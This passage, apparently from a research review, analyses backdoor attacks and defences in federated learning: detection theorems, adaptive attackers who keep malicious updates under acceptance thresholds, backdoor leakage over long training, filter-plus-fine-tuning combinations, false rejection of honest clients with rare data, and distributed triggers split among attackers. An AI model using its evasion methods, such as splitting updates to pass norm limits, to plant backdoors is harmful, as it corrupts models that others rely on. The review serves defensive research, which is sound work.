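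Write k for the number of backdoor inputs and ε for the largest alteration that any of them needs. Let ρ be the smallest singular value of the matrix that holds the layer's responses to all the examples. It is close to zero if the response to one example is nearly a combination of the responses to others. The size of the weight change is then at most

ε × √k / ρ

With ε = 0.1, k = 100 and ρ = 2, the change is at most 0.5. Lowering ρ to 0.01 raises the bound to 100, which is too large to show that the backdoor would be hard to notice. The theorem also gives a lower bound, which grows as backdoor inputs become more similar to ordinary ones. This is one reason to choose rare inputs.

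The theorem covers fully connected networks whose weight matrices have a norm of at most 1. It also requires the layer's responses to all the examples, ordinary and backdoor, to be linearly independent, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. Covering the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 along with the backdoor examples would therefore take more than 50,000 neurons. A narrower layer can satisfy the condition for fewer images, but the theorem then guarantees nothing about the changed network's outputs on the rest.

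Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which remains an unsolved problem. Their conclusion holds if a defender wants to be sure that no nearby set of weights contains a backdoor. A federated server has the easier task of stopping attackers from moving the global model to such weights through updates that it can measure, shorten and average with honest ones, and their theorem does not cover that process.

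Another result concerns detection by a defender who has a trained network f and a function g that gives the correct answer for every input. Deciding whether f and g agree everywhere is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a question about two such functions. The result covers the worst case of finding any disagreement at all, so it does not show that backdoors in typical trained networks are hard to find. It is also not about comparing updates.

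The other result constructs a pair of functions that differ only in a tiny region. The inputs are images with n pixels, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. One function is always zero, while the other is positive only when the average pixel value exceeds some cut-off. The proof sketch sets the cut-off at one half, which half of all images would exceed, but a higher cut-off gives the intended result. With 1,000 pixels and a cut-off of three quarters, the chance that a random image falls in the region is below 1 in 10⁵⁴. Both functions are flat everywhere else, so gradients there give no information about where the region is.

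This result rules out only one kind of search on one artificial example, but it does support the weaker claim that testing a finished model on ordinary data can easily miss a backdoor on rare inputs. The theorems therefore give a server a reason not to rely on inspecting the final model, but they do not show that every acceptance criterion must fail.

### An attacker who knows the threshold

To keep most honest updates, a server has to accept a range of scores wide enough to cover the differences between honest clients. An adaptive attacker can then look for the most harmful update whose score falls within that range.

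Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold that accepts 95% of honest updates is then about 13.3, which leaves the attacker a margin of 3.3 above the average honest client. If the clients' data is more heterogeneous and the standard deviation is 5, the same acceptance rate requires a threshold of about 18.2 and the margin grows to 8.2, even though the server has set the threshold correctly in both cases. Keeping the threshold secret helps only a little, because every client can train honestly on its own data and learn roughly what a normal update looks like.

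Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, tested adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, all participating in every round. Their attacker knew the defence and saw every honest update before sending its own, which a real attacker normally could not expect. When one client was malicious, Krum selected its update in every round. They also tested median-of-means, which averages the updates within random groups of clients and takes the median of those averages. One malicious client could not plant a backdoor against it, but two succeeded 100% of the time.

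Eight attackers succeeded whatever norm limit the server chose. Tighter limits only delayed the backdoor, and they reduced clean accuracy by up to 20%. The attackers need to know the limit but don't need to see the honest updates, so this attack is closer to what a real attacker could do. But the attackers made up 40% of the 20 clients, far above the share at which advocates of norm limits expect the limits to work.

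The argument gives good reason to distrust detection rates measured on attackers who ignore the defence. It does not prove that the margin is always wide enough for a backdoor, and a norm limit still caps how far even a fully informed attacker can move the model in one round.

A server can also narrow the margin by requiring each update to pass several tests, but it will then reject more honest updates. If two independent tests each reject 5% of honest updates, together they reject nearly 10%. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* describes a server that instead keeps a trust score for each client across rounds. It excludes any client whose score is negative, even if the client's latest update falls in the cluster that the server prefers. An attacker then has to behave acceptably over many rounds, which is harder, though a patient attacker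 may still manage it.

### Small errors over a long training run

Many federated models never stop training, because the data keeps changing. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) describes a resulting problem called backdoor leakage. A defence may remove most malicious updates in each round, so the model learns the backdoor much more slowly than its main task. But if a few malicious updates always get through and training lasts long enough, the model learns the backdoor too.

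In their experiments, the server drew 50 clients per round. If 3% of all clients are malicious, a round contains 1.5 malicious updates on average. A filter that catches 90% of them lets through 0.15 per round, or 180 over 1,200 rounds.

The first test of leakage used EMNIST digits with 3% malicious clients and reportedly ran for 12,000 rounds (the later experiments lasted 1,200). The trigger was a small black square in a corner of the image. The attack success rate eventually approached 100% under every existing defence tested, including added noise, clipping with noise, the geometric median and two versions of SPECTRE, a statistical filter first designed for centralised training.

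Early stopping worked with 3% malicious clients, because the model reached 99% accuracy on the main task while the attack success rate was still no more than 1%. With 25% malicious clients, however, the model learned the backdoor faster than the main task, so there was no good moment to stop. Early stopping also prevents the model from adapting to new data, which is the purpose of continual training.

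### Two models instead of one

The proposed remedy trains two models in parallel. The server trains a *backbone* model continually on every client's updates, without any defence, so this model keeps up with new data but also learns the backdoor. The server also trains a *shadow* model from scratch, using only clients that pass a filter, and stops training it early.

In use, the system runs each input through the backbone first. If the backbone gives any label other than the attacker's target, the system accepts that answer, because the backdoor can only push inputs towards the target. If the backbone gives the target label, the system uses the shadow model's answer. When the backbone's accuracy on the target class changes by more than two percentage points, the server discards the shadow model, then trains a new one once the backbone has settled again.

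To filter the clients, the server collects from each client the average of the model's internal representations of that client's images with the target label. The server estimates how these averages vary among honest clients, rescales them so that honest variation is equal in every direction, and rejects the clients whose averages lie farthest out. It sets the threshold to reject about 1.5 times the expected number of attackers. If the expected share of malicious clients is 15% of 50, it rejects about 11.

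The table gives attack success rates when all clients have similar data. The "best other defence" is whichever of the five existing defences did best in that test.

| Malicious clients | EMNIST, best other defence | EMNIST, two models | CIFAR-10, best other defence | CIFAR-10, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 99.0% | 0.7% | 75.8% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 99.3% | 1.0% | 88.3% | 3.6% |
| 35% | 100% | 3.1% | 89.3% | 9.7% |
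| 45% | 100% | 5.0% | 90.9% | 18.7% |

The gap is large, but much of it comes from stopping early, which the other defences in the table did not do. When Wang, Hayase and colleagues also stopped the SPECTRE filter early, the gap was much smaller on unchanging data. The backbone helped when the data changed. After they cut the number of images of four digits to a tenth, the two-model system still had 99.7% accuracy and an attack success rate of 1%, while the versions without a backbone had to learn those digits again from few examples.

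The theory explains why filtering and early stopping should be combined. For a simple two-layer network with L classes, early stopping provably prevents the backdoor if the malicious share is at most 1/(4(L − 1)), which is about 2.8% for ten classes. The filter is meant to bring the share below that level. If honest and malicious representations follow normal distributions whose centres are far enough apart, the filter reduces a malicious share of α to at most a constant times α³. If the constant were 1, a share of 15% would fall to about 0.3%.

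The proof requires at least on the order of d²/α³ clients, where d is the number of dimensions of the representations and α is the fraction of malicious clients. The experiments reduced the representations to 32 dimensions. With 15% malicious clients, that makes about 300,000 clients per round, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, but the experiments used 50. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the results in the table, although it explains the design.

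The practical assumptions are also demanding. The server has to know the attacker's target label or detect it with a separate method. It also needs an upper bound on the share of malicious clients, and in the experiments it had the exact share. Malicious clients could choose any data but otherwise followed the protocol, so they could not scale their updates.

On heterogeneous EMNIST data, with each client holding one person's handwriting, the attack success rate was 3% with 15% malicious clients and 11% with 45% when clients sent a separate average for the target label. When they sent only one average over all their images, the rate was between 57% and 74%. Wang, Hayase and colleagues warn that a low success rate is not zero, and that purely statistical defences like theirs are a poor fit where a single backdoored input could cause serious harm.

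Leakage matters mainly for backdoors that honest training does not remove, such as those with an artificial trigger. For these backdoors, a filter's success rate in a short experiment is a poor predictor of how well it will protect a system that trains for years.

### A filter for large deviations and fine-tuning for small ones

Fenaux and colleagues turn the idea of a second defence into a general principle. Write δ for the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious update in a round. Their argument runs as follows:

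1. A filter or robust averaging rule works better as δ grows, because malicious updates then stand out from the honest majority. Above some value δ₁, it stops the backdoor.
2. Fine-tuning the finished model on a little clean data works better as δ shrinks, because the model is then closer to one without a backdoor. Below some value δ₂, it removes the backdoor.
3. An attacker who faces both defences can succeed only if δ lies between δ₂ and δ₁.
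4. If δ₁ is smaller than δ₂, no such value exists and every attack fails.

Suppose the filter stops everything with a δ above 4 and fine-tuning removes everything with a δ below 3. An attacker can still succeed with a δ of 3.5. The operator can close the gap with a stricter filter that stops everything above 2.5, or with more aggressive fine-tuning, but either may reduce clean accuracy.

Adding defences at random does not work, because two that stop the same kind of attack leave the other kind untouched. Fenaux and colleagues criticise an earlier combination of pruning and fine-tuning because both remove weak backdoors and neither stops a large malicious update. They think *FLAME* has the opposite weakness, because its filter, clipping and noise leave it open to small updates from many attackers. Nine malicious clients out of 20 had defeated it in earlier tests.

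The principle helps in choosing defences but does not prove that a given pair will work. Fenaux and colleagues argue informally that δ₁ and δ₂ exist but do not calculate either. Two attacks with the same δ can point in different directions, and one may be much harder to remove. The distance δ also describes only a single round, and small malicious updates over hundreds of rounds can add up to a firmly embedded backdoor, as in backdoor leakage. Fine-tuning may then fail even though δ was always small. Only tests can show whether the two defences meet at an acceptable accuracy.

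### Results and the cost in clean accuracy

Their best combination, Krum⁺, uses Krum during training and fine-tuning afterwards. The fine-tuning repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate to remove the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it ruined the model until they limited the size of each training step.

In the main tests, the server had 2,000 clean images, 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The attacker adapted to each filter. The table covers attacks whose trigger was a small pixel pattern. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the clean accuracy, both measured after fine-tuning and averaged over three runs.

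| Malicious clients out of 20 | Krum and fine-tuning | Norm limit and fine-tuning | Fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% / 76.2% | 17.3% / 84.2% | 87.5% / 79.0% |
| 2 | 10.9% / 75.1% | 40.3% / 84.0% | 93.7% / 79.4% |
| 4 | 19.1% / 74.9% | 67.9% / 83.5% | 91.5% / 80.3% |
| 8 | 36.3% / 76.0% | 84.0% / 84.0% | 98.7% / 82.2% |

Fenaux and colleagues count an attack as successful if it works on more than half of the triggered images. By this standard, Krum⁺ defeated all eight attacks in the main tests, four with this trigger and four with one blended into the whole image. The norm limit with fine-tuning defeated four, and fine-tuning alone defeated one. But the standard is lenient, since with eight attackers, a backdoor that counted as defeated still worked on more than a third of the images.

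The reported loss in clean accuracy is at most 4.05 percentage points, but this compares Krum⁺ with Krum alone, which had already lowered accuracy by discarding all but one update per round. Compared with undefended plain averaging under attack, Krum⁺ lost about 7 to 12 points. The norm limit with fine-tuning kept accuracy near 84%, so an operator who expects only one attacker might reasonably prefer it.

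With 500 clean images instead of 2,000, Krum⁺ still defeated all eight attacks, but fine-tuning reduced accuracy by 10 to 18 points, to between 57% and 64%. The smaller set made the other combinations better at removing backdoors, possibly because the model overfitted to the new images and lost more of what it had learned, including the backdoor.

Krum⁺ also kept the success rate of every attack below 50% on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous clients. On MNIST it reduced the attack success rate to between 9% and 24%, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. But a model trained only on the server's 2,400 clean MNIST digits reached 94.7% accuracy, within three points of the federated model. A server with that much clean data for an easy task gains little from federated learning and may not need to accept the risk of a backdoor.

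Like TAG and FLTrust, fine-tuning requires the server to hold clean data, so the same practical objections apply. Its advantage over them is that the server needs the data only after training and can run ordinary secure aggregation until then, as long as the filter allows it. A norm limit with proofs does, but Krum doesn't because it has to compare individual updates. If training continues after release, the server would have to fine-tune each version of the model before sending it out.

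### What a filter contributes to the combination

Defenders of thresholds can cite the same results. With Krum, the attack success rate in these tests was between 97% and 100% before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning removed the backdoor in all eight cases after training with Krum, and in only one case without it. To get past Krum, the attacker had to keep the malicious update close to the honest ones, which apparently left a weaker backdoor that fine-tuning could remove. A filter can therefore be useful even if an adaptive attacker always gets past it. The two-model system similarly depends on its filter, because early stopping fails when the malicious share is high.

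Lavond and colleagues also recommend combining defenses. They suggest that TAG could remove suspicious models first and leave the rest to another filter or a more robust averaging method. *FLAME* and AlignIns already combine a filter with clipping.

The remaining disagreement is over how far an operator can rely on the threshold alone. Supporters of TAG can cite tests that needed no second stage, but the attacks in those tests were designed without TAG in mind. A server that already holds clean data for TAG could add fine-tuning fairly easily, though it might need more data. TAG's reference worked with small trusted datasets, whereas fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 images instead of 500 raised accuracy by about 12 to 16 points.

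## How many honest clients a working threshold turns away

The more the scores of honest and malicious updates overlap, the less an operator can rely on a threshold. Differences between clients' data increase this overlap. *BoBa* (2024) explains that outlier detectors assume honest updates resemble each other, which stops being true when clients hold different kinds of data.

The four views differ on how many honest clients a working threshold rejects. Supporters of norm limits expect hardly any false rejections, because clipping rejects nobody. Those who compare clients with each other expect a well-chosen score to separate honest clients from malicious ones, even when honest clients differ. Those who use a trusted reference expect the same if the root data resembles honest clients' data. The fourth view is that an attacker who knows the threshold can always create some overlap between the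 two groups.

### Simulating clients that differ

Researchers usually simulate varied clients by dividing a public dataset unevenly. For each client they draw class shares that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution. One number, the concentration α, controls how even the shares are. With C classes, each share averages 1/C, and its standard deviation is

√((1/C) × (1 − 1/C) / (Cα + 1))

The chance that two random images from the same client belong to the same class is, on average, (α + 1)/(Cα + 1). Its inverse is roughly the number of classes the client effectively has. For ten classes, the formulas give these values:

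| Concentration | Standard deviation of a class share | Classes with under 1% of the client's data | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 points | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 12 points | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 9 points | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 0 | 10.0 |

At a concentration of 10,000, a client with 500 images has about 50 of each class, so all clients have practically the same mix of classes. At 0.5, a typical client has almost no images of two of the ten classes. The skew also depends on the number of classes. At 0.1, a client has about two effective classes if there are ten in total, and about ten if there are a hundred.

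Lavond and colleagues used a concentration of 10,000 in their main tests of TAG and 1 in their tests with unbalanced clients. Most of the tests below use lower concentrations, so TAG's good results come from comparatively easy conditions.

This method varies only the mix of classes. Every client's cars come from the same collection of photographs, so no client has a kind of car that the others lack. The test therefore includes no clients like a person with unusual handwriting or a hospital with a different scanner, and a low false rejection rate is weak evidence that a rule would accept their updates.

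### Moving the threshold

Suppose 16 honest and 4 malicious clients take part in a round, and the server rejects every client that scores above a threshold. Malicious scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 2. Honest scores have a mean of 10, with a standard deviation of 2 if the clients' data is similar and 4 if it is varied.

| Threshold | Honest rejected, similar data | Honest rejected, varied data | Malicious accepted |
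|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 31% | 40% | 2% |
| 12 | 16% | 31% | 7% |
| 13 | 7% | 23% | 16% |
| 14 | 2% | 16% | 31% |

When clients have similar data, a server with a threshold of 12 rejects between two and three honest clients per round and accepts a malicious one about every fourth round. Raising the threshold to 14 makes the server accept nearly all honest clients, but also more than one malicious client per round. When clients have varied data, the server would need a threshold of 16 to bring false rejections down to 7%, and it would then accept 69% of malicious updates.

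Plotting one error rate against the other for every possible threshold gives an error curve. Changing the threshold only selects another point on that curve, while improving the score changes the curve. A single pair of error rates therefore can't show whether a rule has few false rejections because its score is better or just because its threshold is looser.

### Measured error rates

Three papers from 2026 report both errors for several rules. Abacha and colleagues used a concentration of 0.5 and had all 20 clients take part in every round. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam used a concentration of 0.9 and drew 10 of 100 clients per round. Their rule, FedMAST, compares many structural features of each update with those of other updates in the round and of updates accepted earlier. In *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*,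 Kim, Cai and colleagues tested a rule called SURA with a concentration of 0.1 and 20 clients. The ranges in the table cover different attacks.

| Rule | Dataset and concentration | Malicious clients in a round | Honest updates rejected | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURA | CIFAR-100, 0.1 | 4 of 20 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| FedSurrogate | CIFAR-100, 0.5 | 4 of 20 | 2.3–7.9% | 0.2–1.2% |
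| FedSurrogate | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 4 of 20 | 5.2–9.1% | 0.2–1.0% |
| FedMAST | CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 1 to 4 of 10 | 4.2–23.8% | 0–7.7% |
| FLAME | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 4 of 20 | 31.9% | 0–0.2% |
| FLAME | CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 3 or 4 of 10 | 18.1–26.2% | 15.8–50.3% |
| AlignIns | CIFAR-100, 0.5 | 4 of 20 | 6.2–28.9% | 0–4.2% |
| AlignIns | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 4 of 20 | 40.3–42.2% | 65.0–69.5% |
| AlignIns | CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 3 or 4 of 10 | 51.8–65.2% | 18.9–53.8% |
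| Multi-Krum | CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 1 of 10 | 50.8% | 57.0% |
| Snowball | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 4 of 20 | 87.6% | 0% |

Some of these rates probably reflect a rule's settings more than the clients' data. FLAME rejected between 31% and 32% of honest clients on all four of Abacha and colleagues' datasets. With 20 clients, 16 of them honest, it requires a cluster of at least 11. If it accepts exactly 11 honest clients, it rejects the other 5, or 31% of the honest clients. Abacha and colleagues also tested a simplified version of Snowball, another clustering rule, which rejected about 14 of the 16 honest clients on every dataset.

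Multi-Krum rejected 51% of honest updates and 43% of malicious ones, so rejecting updates at random would have worked about as well. AlignIns did worse than chance on CIFAR-10 at 0.5, rejecting about 41% of honest updates but only about a third of malicious ones.

Xu and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 1.8% for AlignIns, which matched that of a perfect filter. Abacha and colleagues later measured 61%, also on CIFAR-10 with a concentration of 0.5 and 4 malicious clients among 20. Their tests used a larger network, a different trigger and attackers who trained for longer. Any of these could explain the gap, which is a reason for caution about every rule in the table that only its inventors have tested.

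The FedSurrogate paper reports that the method's false rejections stay below 10%, but they reached 16.4% on CIFAR-10 against an attack that poisons only a few layers. The paper also claims the lowest rate in every test, but in one CIFAR-100 test FedSurrogate rejected 7.9% of honest clients, while FoolsGold rejected 1.0% and caught slightly more attackers.

### Where the threshold sits and what the score measures

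Xu and colleagues varied AlignIns's two cut-offs on heterogeneous data. On CIFAR-10, setting both to 0.5, 1 and 2 gave attack success rates of 0.6%, 1.7% and 57% against a standard pixel-trigger attack. If honest scores were normal and the two tests independent, these cut-offs would reject about 85%, 53% and 9% of honest updates. The only setting that would have accepted most honest updates therefore failed to stop the attack. At 0.5, the model classified 76% of triggered images correctly, compared with 81% at the default of 1. Xu and colleagues suspect that the filter had discarded useful honest updates.

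On CIFAR-100 the attack success rate stayed below 1% at all three settings, so the loosest would have been enough. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, and so has no direct way to tell which of these two situations applies.

FedSurrogate's rescue limit decides which suspected clients return to the average. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 on CIFAR-10 cut false rejections from 24.7% to 3.7%, and the rule caught 99.8% of malicious clients at both settings. However, Abacha and colleagues chose 0.4 from this comparison, which relied on knowing which clients were malicious.

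Kim and colleagues instead chose SURA's threshold to meet a target rate of false rejections. The server takes each client's model and trains it in the wrong direction for 12 steps, which raises its loss (a measure of its errors) on ten clean images. It rejects clients whose loss rises unusually far above the median. Kim and colleagues first ran training without attackers and set the threshold so that 2% of honest clients' scores exceeded it. In later tests, 1.65% did. With other sets of ten images, the rate stayed between 1.4% and 2.1%, and the rule missed at most 8% of malicious updates.

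This is the best evidence that a threshold can work with very uneven class shares, but the result depends on calibration. When Kim and colleagues applied the same settings to CIFAR-10 with a different network and a concentration of 0.5, the average attack success rate rose from 0.5% to 26%. An operator would have to recalibrate for each model, using clients known to be honest and as varied as the real ones.

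A test of FedMAST supports the second view, that the choice of score matters more than the threshold. One of its features tracks how the structure of each client's updates drifts over the rounds. Against an attack that aligns malicious updates with honest ones layer by layer, FedMAST caught 99.7% of malicious updates with this feature and 29.6% without it. Malicious and honest updates overlapped heavily on the other features but hardly at all on this one. However, FedMAST still rejected 23% of honest updates with the feature, barely fewer than the 25% it rejected without it.

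The third view works poorly when the root data doesn't represent the clients well. In Kim and colleagues' tests, FLTrust had 500 clean images for 100 classes. Clean accuracy was 27%, about half that of plain averaging, and the backdoor still succeeded 93% of the time. Tusar and Sazid found a similar problem with network traffic at a concentration of 0.1, where the attack success rate was 86% with FLTrust and 48% with RepGuard.

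### Clients the server rejects again and again

FedMAST rejected 13.5% of honest updates across Subramanian and colleagues' six main experiments, but the rate varied widely between clients. For five clients it was 69%. These five supplied 6.5% of the honest updates and accounted for a third of the false rejections. For the other clients, the rate works out at just under 10%. A client in these tests took part about 20 times in 200 rounds, so the server used around 18 updates from a typical client and 6 from each of the five.

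Greater heterogeneity raised the average false-rejection rate, and rejections still fell unevenly across clients. At concentrations from 0.3 to 0.7, FedMAST rejected 24% to 29% of honest updates under the layer-alignment attack. The five clients with the most false rejections in each run had 82% to 93% of their updates rejected.

It is unclear why these clients were rejected. In one run at 0.3, Subramanian and colleagues compared the class mix of five repeatedly rejected clients with that of the whole population. The most common class made up 43% of their data, compared with 46% overall, and their classes were about as evenly spread. An operator therefore couldn't have identified these clients by looking for lopsided data. An unusual combination of classes could still be the cause, because these measures don't show which classes a client has.

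The TAG threshold can produce the same pattern. Under the uniform assumption from the third view, with ten classes and a coefficient of 2, the server rejects an ordinary honest client about 0.05% of the time. Now suppose one client's data is unusual enough that its training can shift the logits of one class three times as far as an ordinary client's. The trusted user's largest distance averages 10/11 of the ordinary limit, so the server rejects this client with probability

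1 − (2 × 10/11)/3 ≈ 39%

Lowering the coefficient to 1.1 raises this to about 72%, partly because the client's nine ordinary classes then sometimes exceed the threshold too. Lavond and colleagues examined the coefficient with heterogeneous clients and suggest that many kinds of data may not need a large one. Even if that is true of most clients, a few may need a much larger one.

Such exclusions barely change clean accuracy. In the run at 0.3, it fell only from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% at the end. Five of 100 clients hold about 5% of the data, so if the model became ten points less accurate for them alone, overall accuracy would fall by half a point. In this experiment the five probably lost little, because other clients held images from the same collection. On real data, other clients may have no similar examples, so the excluded clients could be seriously harmed even if overall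 accuracy fell by only half a point.

The total accuracy lost by rejecting honest clients is easier to measure in runs without an attack, because every rejection is then a mistake. With similar clients, AlignIns reduced accuracy by 0.8 points on both CIFAR datasets. With less similar clients (a concentration of 0.5), it reduced accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100. Rejecting a client lowers accuracy more when the remaining clients' data cannot replace the information it contributed.

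Research on fairness suggests that honest clients with rare data are the most likely to be turned away. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues showing that standard robust methods can filter out such clients, particularly members of minority groups. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* (2025) finds that three robust training methods can make a model unfair. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which systems undervalue or exclude clients with rare data, which marginalises groups that were already underrepresented. Acceptance thresholds could easily start such a loop. A model that has never learned from a client fits that client's data badly, so the client's next update has to change the model more and looks even more suspicious.

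These findings suggest that the harm is likely, but not how large it is. To measure it, researchers would have to test the final model on the rejected clients' own data, and few seem to have done so.

### Reducing a client's influence instead of rejecting it

A server that is unsure about an update can reduce its weight instead of rejecting it. Suppose the server suspects all 4 malicious clients among 20, and 5 honest ones as well. Rejecting all nine removes the influence of the five honest clients along with that of the attackers. If the server instead gives each suspect a weight of 0.3, the total weight is 11 + 9 × 0.3 = 13.7. The five honest clients then have 11% of the average instead of 25%, and the attackers have 9% instead of 20%. Down-weighting therefore reduces the harm from false rejections and the benefit of correct detections in the same proportion.

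Whether 9% is acceptable depends on how rare the trigger is and how long the attack lasts.

Clipping leaves updates of ordinary length unchanged, whether they come from unusual honest clients or from attackers, so it cannot replace a filter where one is needed.

FedSurrogate combines down-weighting with replacement. Rescuing wrongly suspected clients added 1.56 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the largest gain from any part of the method. If it fails to rescue an honest client, it replaces that client's version of the layers on which clients differ most. When the client has rare data, those layers may hold what the model could learn only from that client. Overall accuracy would again be a poor measure of this loss.

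Weights alone can also penalise unusual clients. *FLTG* (Wen, Ai and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid discarding honest updates that differ from the rest. The server first drops every update that points away from its root update, as in FLTrust. Among the remaining clients, it finds the one that differs most from the previous global model and gives less weight to those that resemble it. If that client is honest and has rare data, the rule reduces the influence of the clients that could support it.

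*FedPCA* (2025) instead tries to give more weight to clients with rare data and less to clients whose data has wrong labels. In its tests, it did this better than the methods it was compared with. But mislabelling is accidental, while an attacker could deliberately try to imitate a client with rare data to gain the extra weight, so the method would need testing against backdoors before a server could use it as a defence.

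### Error curves for each group of clients

A fair comparison of two scores holds one error rate constant. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of measuring how a model's loss responds, with thresholds calibrated to the same false rejection rate. The three caught 42%, 84% and 94% of malicious clients, and the attack success rates were 82%, 29% and 0.8%. Reducing the share of missed malicious updates from 16% to 6% therefore cut attack success from 29% to 0.8%.

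To settle the dispute between the four views, researchers would need separate whole curves of this kind for clients with common data and clients with rare data, plus the final model's accuracy for each group with and without an attack. If a score separated malicious updates from both groups about equally well, the second view would be right that the problem lies in choosing the score. If the score worked for the rare group only when the root data included their kind of input, the answer would be better root data, as the third view implies. If attackers who know the rule could always score like the rare group, no threshold could keep them out without excluding those clients too, and the server would have to accept both and rely on clipping or a later repair.

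Measuring how often a threshold rejects honest clients takes many more clients than most current tests use. Five honest clients who each take part 20 times give only 100 decisions. If the server rejects 10 of those, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, and the uncertainty is greater if the server tends to reject the same client every time.

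## Whether criteria hold against several attackers at once

The number of honest updates a threshold rejects depends largely on how much honest clients differ, but the number of malicious updates it accepts also depends on how many attackers there are and how they divide the work. Ten attackers send more malicious updates over a training run than one, so a filter with the same error rate accepts more of those updates. The attackers can also split the attack so that each update has to change the model less. If they outnumber the honest clients in a round, they determine what counts as normal in a comparison between clients.

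Splitting an attack among even a few clients makes it much harder to detect from the norms of their updates. Suppose honest updates have a norm of 2, and the attackers together have to add a push of length 6 at right angles to ordinary training. A lone attacker's update has a norm of √(2² + 6²), or about 6.3, which is easy to spot. With four attackers, each adds 1.5 and the norm falls to 2.5. With twelve, each adds 0.5 and the norm is 2.06, so close to 2 that no norm limit could separate them from honest clients. A limit still caps their combined shift at zM/m, but this cap rises with the malicious share.

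The attackers' updates push in a common direction, which comparing the angles between updates might reveal. If the attackers' updates have nothing else in common, the cosine similarity between two of these updates is 0.36 with four attackers but only 0.06 with twelve.

Attackers can also control more clients instead of scaling their updates. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that 8 attackers who scaled their updates could reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while attackers who only poisoned their training data needed 400 clients.

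### Attackers in the population and attackers in a round

A filter sees only the clients in the current round, so the malicious share matters more to it than the compromised share. If an attacker controls 4 of 100 clients and the server draws 10 at random, the probability that exactly k of the 10 are malicious is

C(4, k) × C(96, 10 − k) / C(100, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

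| Attackers in the round | Malicious share | Probability | Expected rounds out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65.2% | 130 |
| 1 | 10% | 30.0% | 60 |
| 2 | 20% | 4.6% | 9 |
| 3 or 4 | 30% or 40% | 0.3% | Fewer than 1 |

Several attackers meet in only 4.9% of rounds. With forced participation, the same four clients would make up 40% of every cohort.

Some papers on defences limit the malicious share of all clients, while others limit the malicious share of those selected for each round. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) assumes that fewer than half of all clients are malicious and calls this a standard assumption. Abacha and colleagues assume the same, while Hu and colleagues assume an honest majority among the clients selected for each round. If 45 of 100 clients are malicious, the first assumption holds, but about half of all possible groups of ten clients have no honest majority.

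### Splitting a trigger among several attackers

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distributed backdoor attack, in which each malicious client trains on only one piece of the trigger, for example one of four short bars of pixels. The attacker later uses all the pieces together, and the global model responds to the complete trigger although no client trained on it.

Xie and colleagues found DBA more effective, longer-lasting and harder to filter than an ordinary attack with the complete trigger. In a test on MNIST, DBA's attack success rate was still 89% after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the ordinary attack. To make the comparison fair, they gave both attacks nearly the same total number of altered pixels. But the four DBA clients each injected a scaled update, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the ordinary attacker injected only one, in round 18. DBA's better result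 could therefore have come from the extra updates instead of from splitting the trigger.

Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoor attacks in November 2026. None compared a split trigger with a complete one used by the same attackers. Lian and colleagues also checked 15 papers that use DBA to test a defence or as a baseline for a new attack. Four do not report how many clients ran DBA, and eight do not report whether those clients took part in every round or the server sampled them.

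Their own experiment makes the missing comparison. It has three main versions:

- one attacker with the complete trigger;
- four attackers, each with the complete trigger;
- four attackers, each with one piece of it.

All versions use the same clients, data and randomly drawn cohorts. Comparing one attacker with four who use the same trigger measures the effect of adding attackers. Comparing the complete trigger with the split one for the same four attackers measures the effect of splitting.

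The study consists of 875 runs on several image datasets and types of network, with five random seeds per test. In the main setting, 100 clients had heterogeneous data (a concentration of 0.5), and the server sampled 10 of them per round for 200 rounds. Training started from a model that had already learned the ordinary task, and the attackers did not scale their updates.

Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every seed across 30 comparisons, and the average gains in each comparison ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest gain came from a test with 14 attackers. With four, the largest average gain was 64.6 points. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, one attacker reached an attack success rate of 51.5% and four reached 87.0%. After another 100 rounds with only honest clients, these rates had fallen to 17.2% and 53.2%.

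The number of malicious updates seems to matter more than the number of clients that send them. Over 200 rounds, the lone attacker was expected to send about 20 updates and the four attackers about 80 in total. When Lian and colleagues reproduced the original DBA setting with scaled updates, a lone attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers who injected once each.

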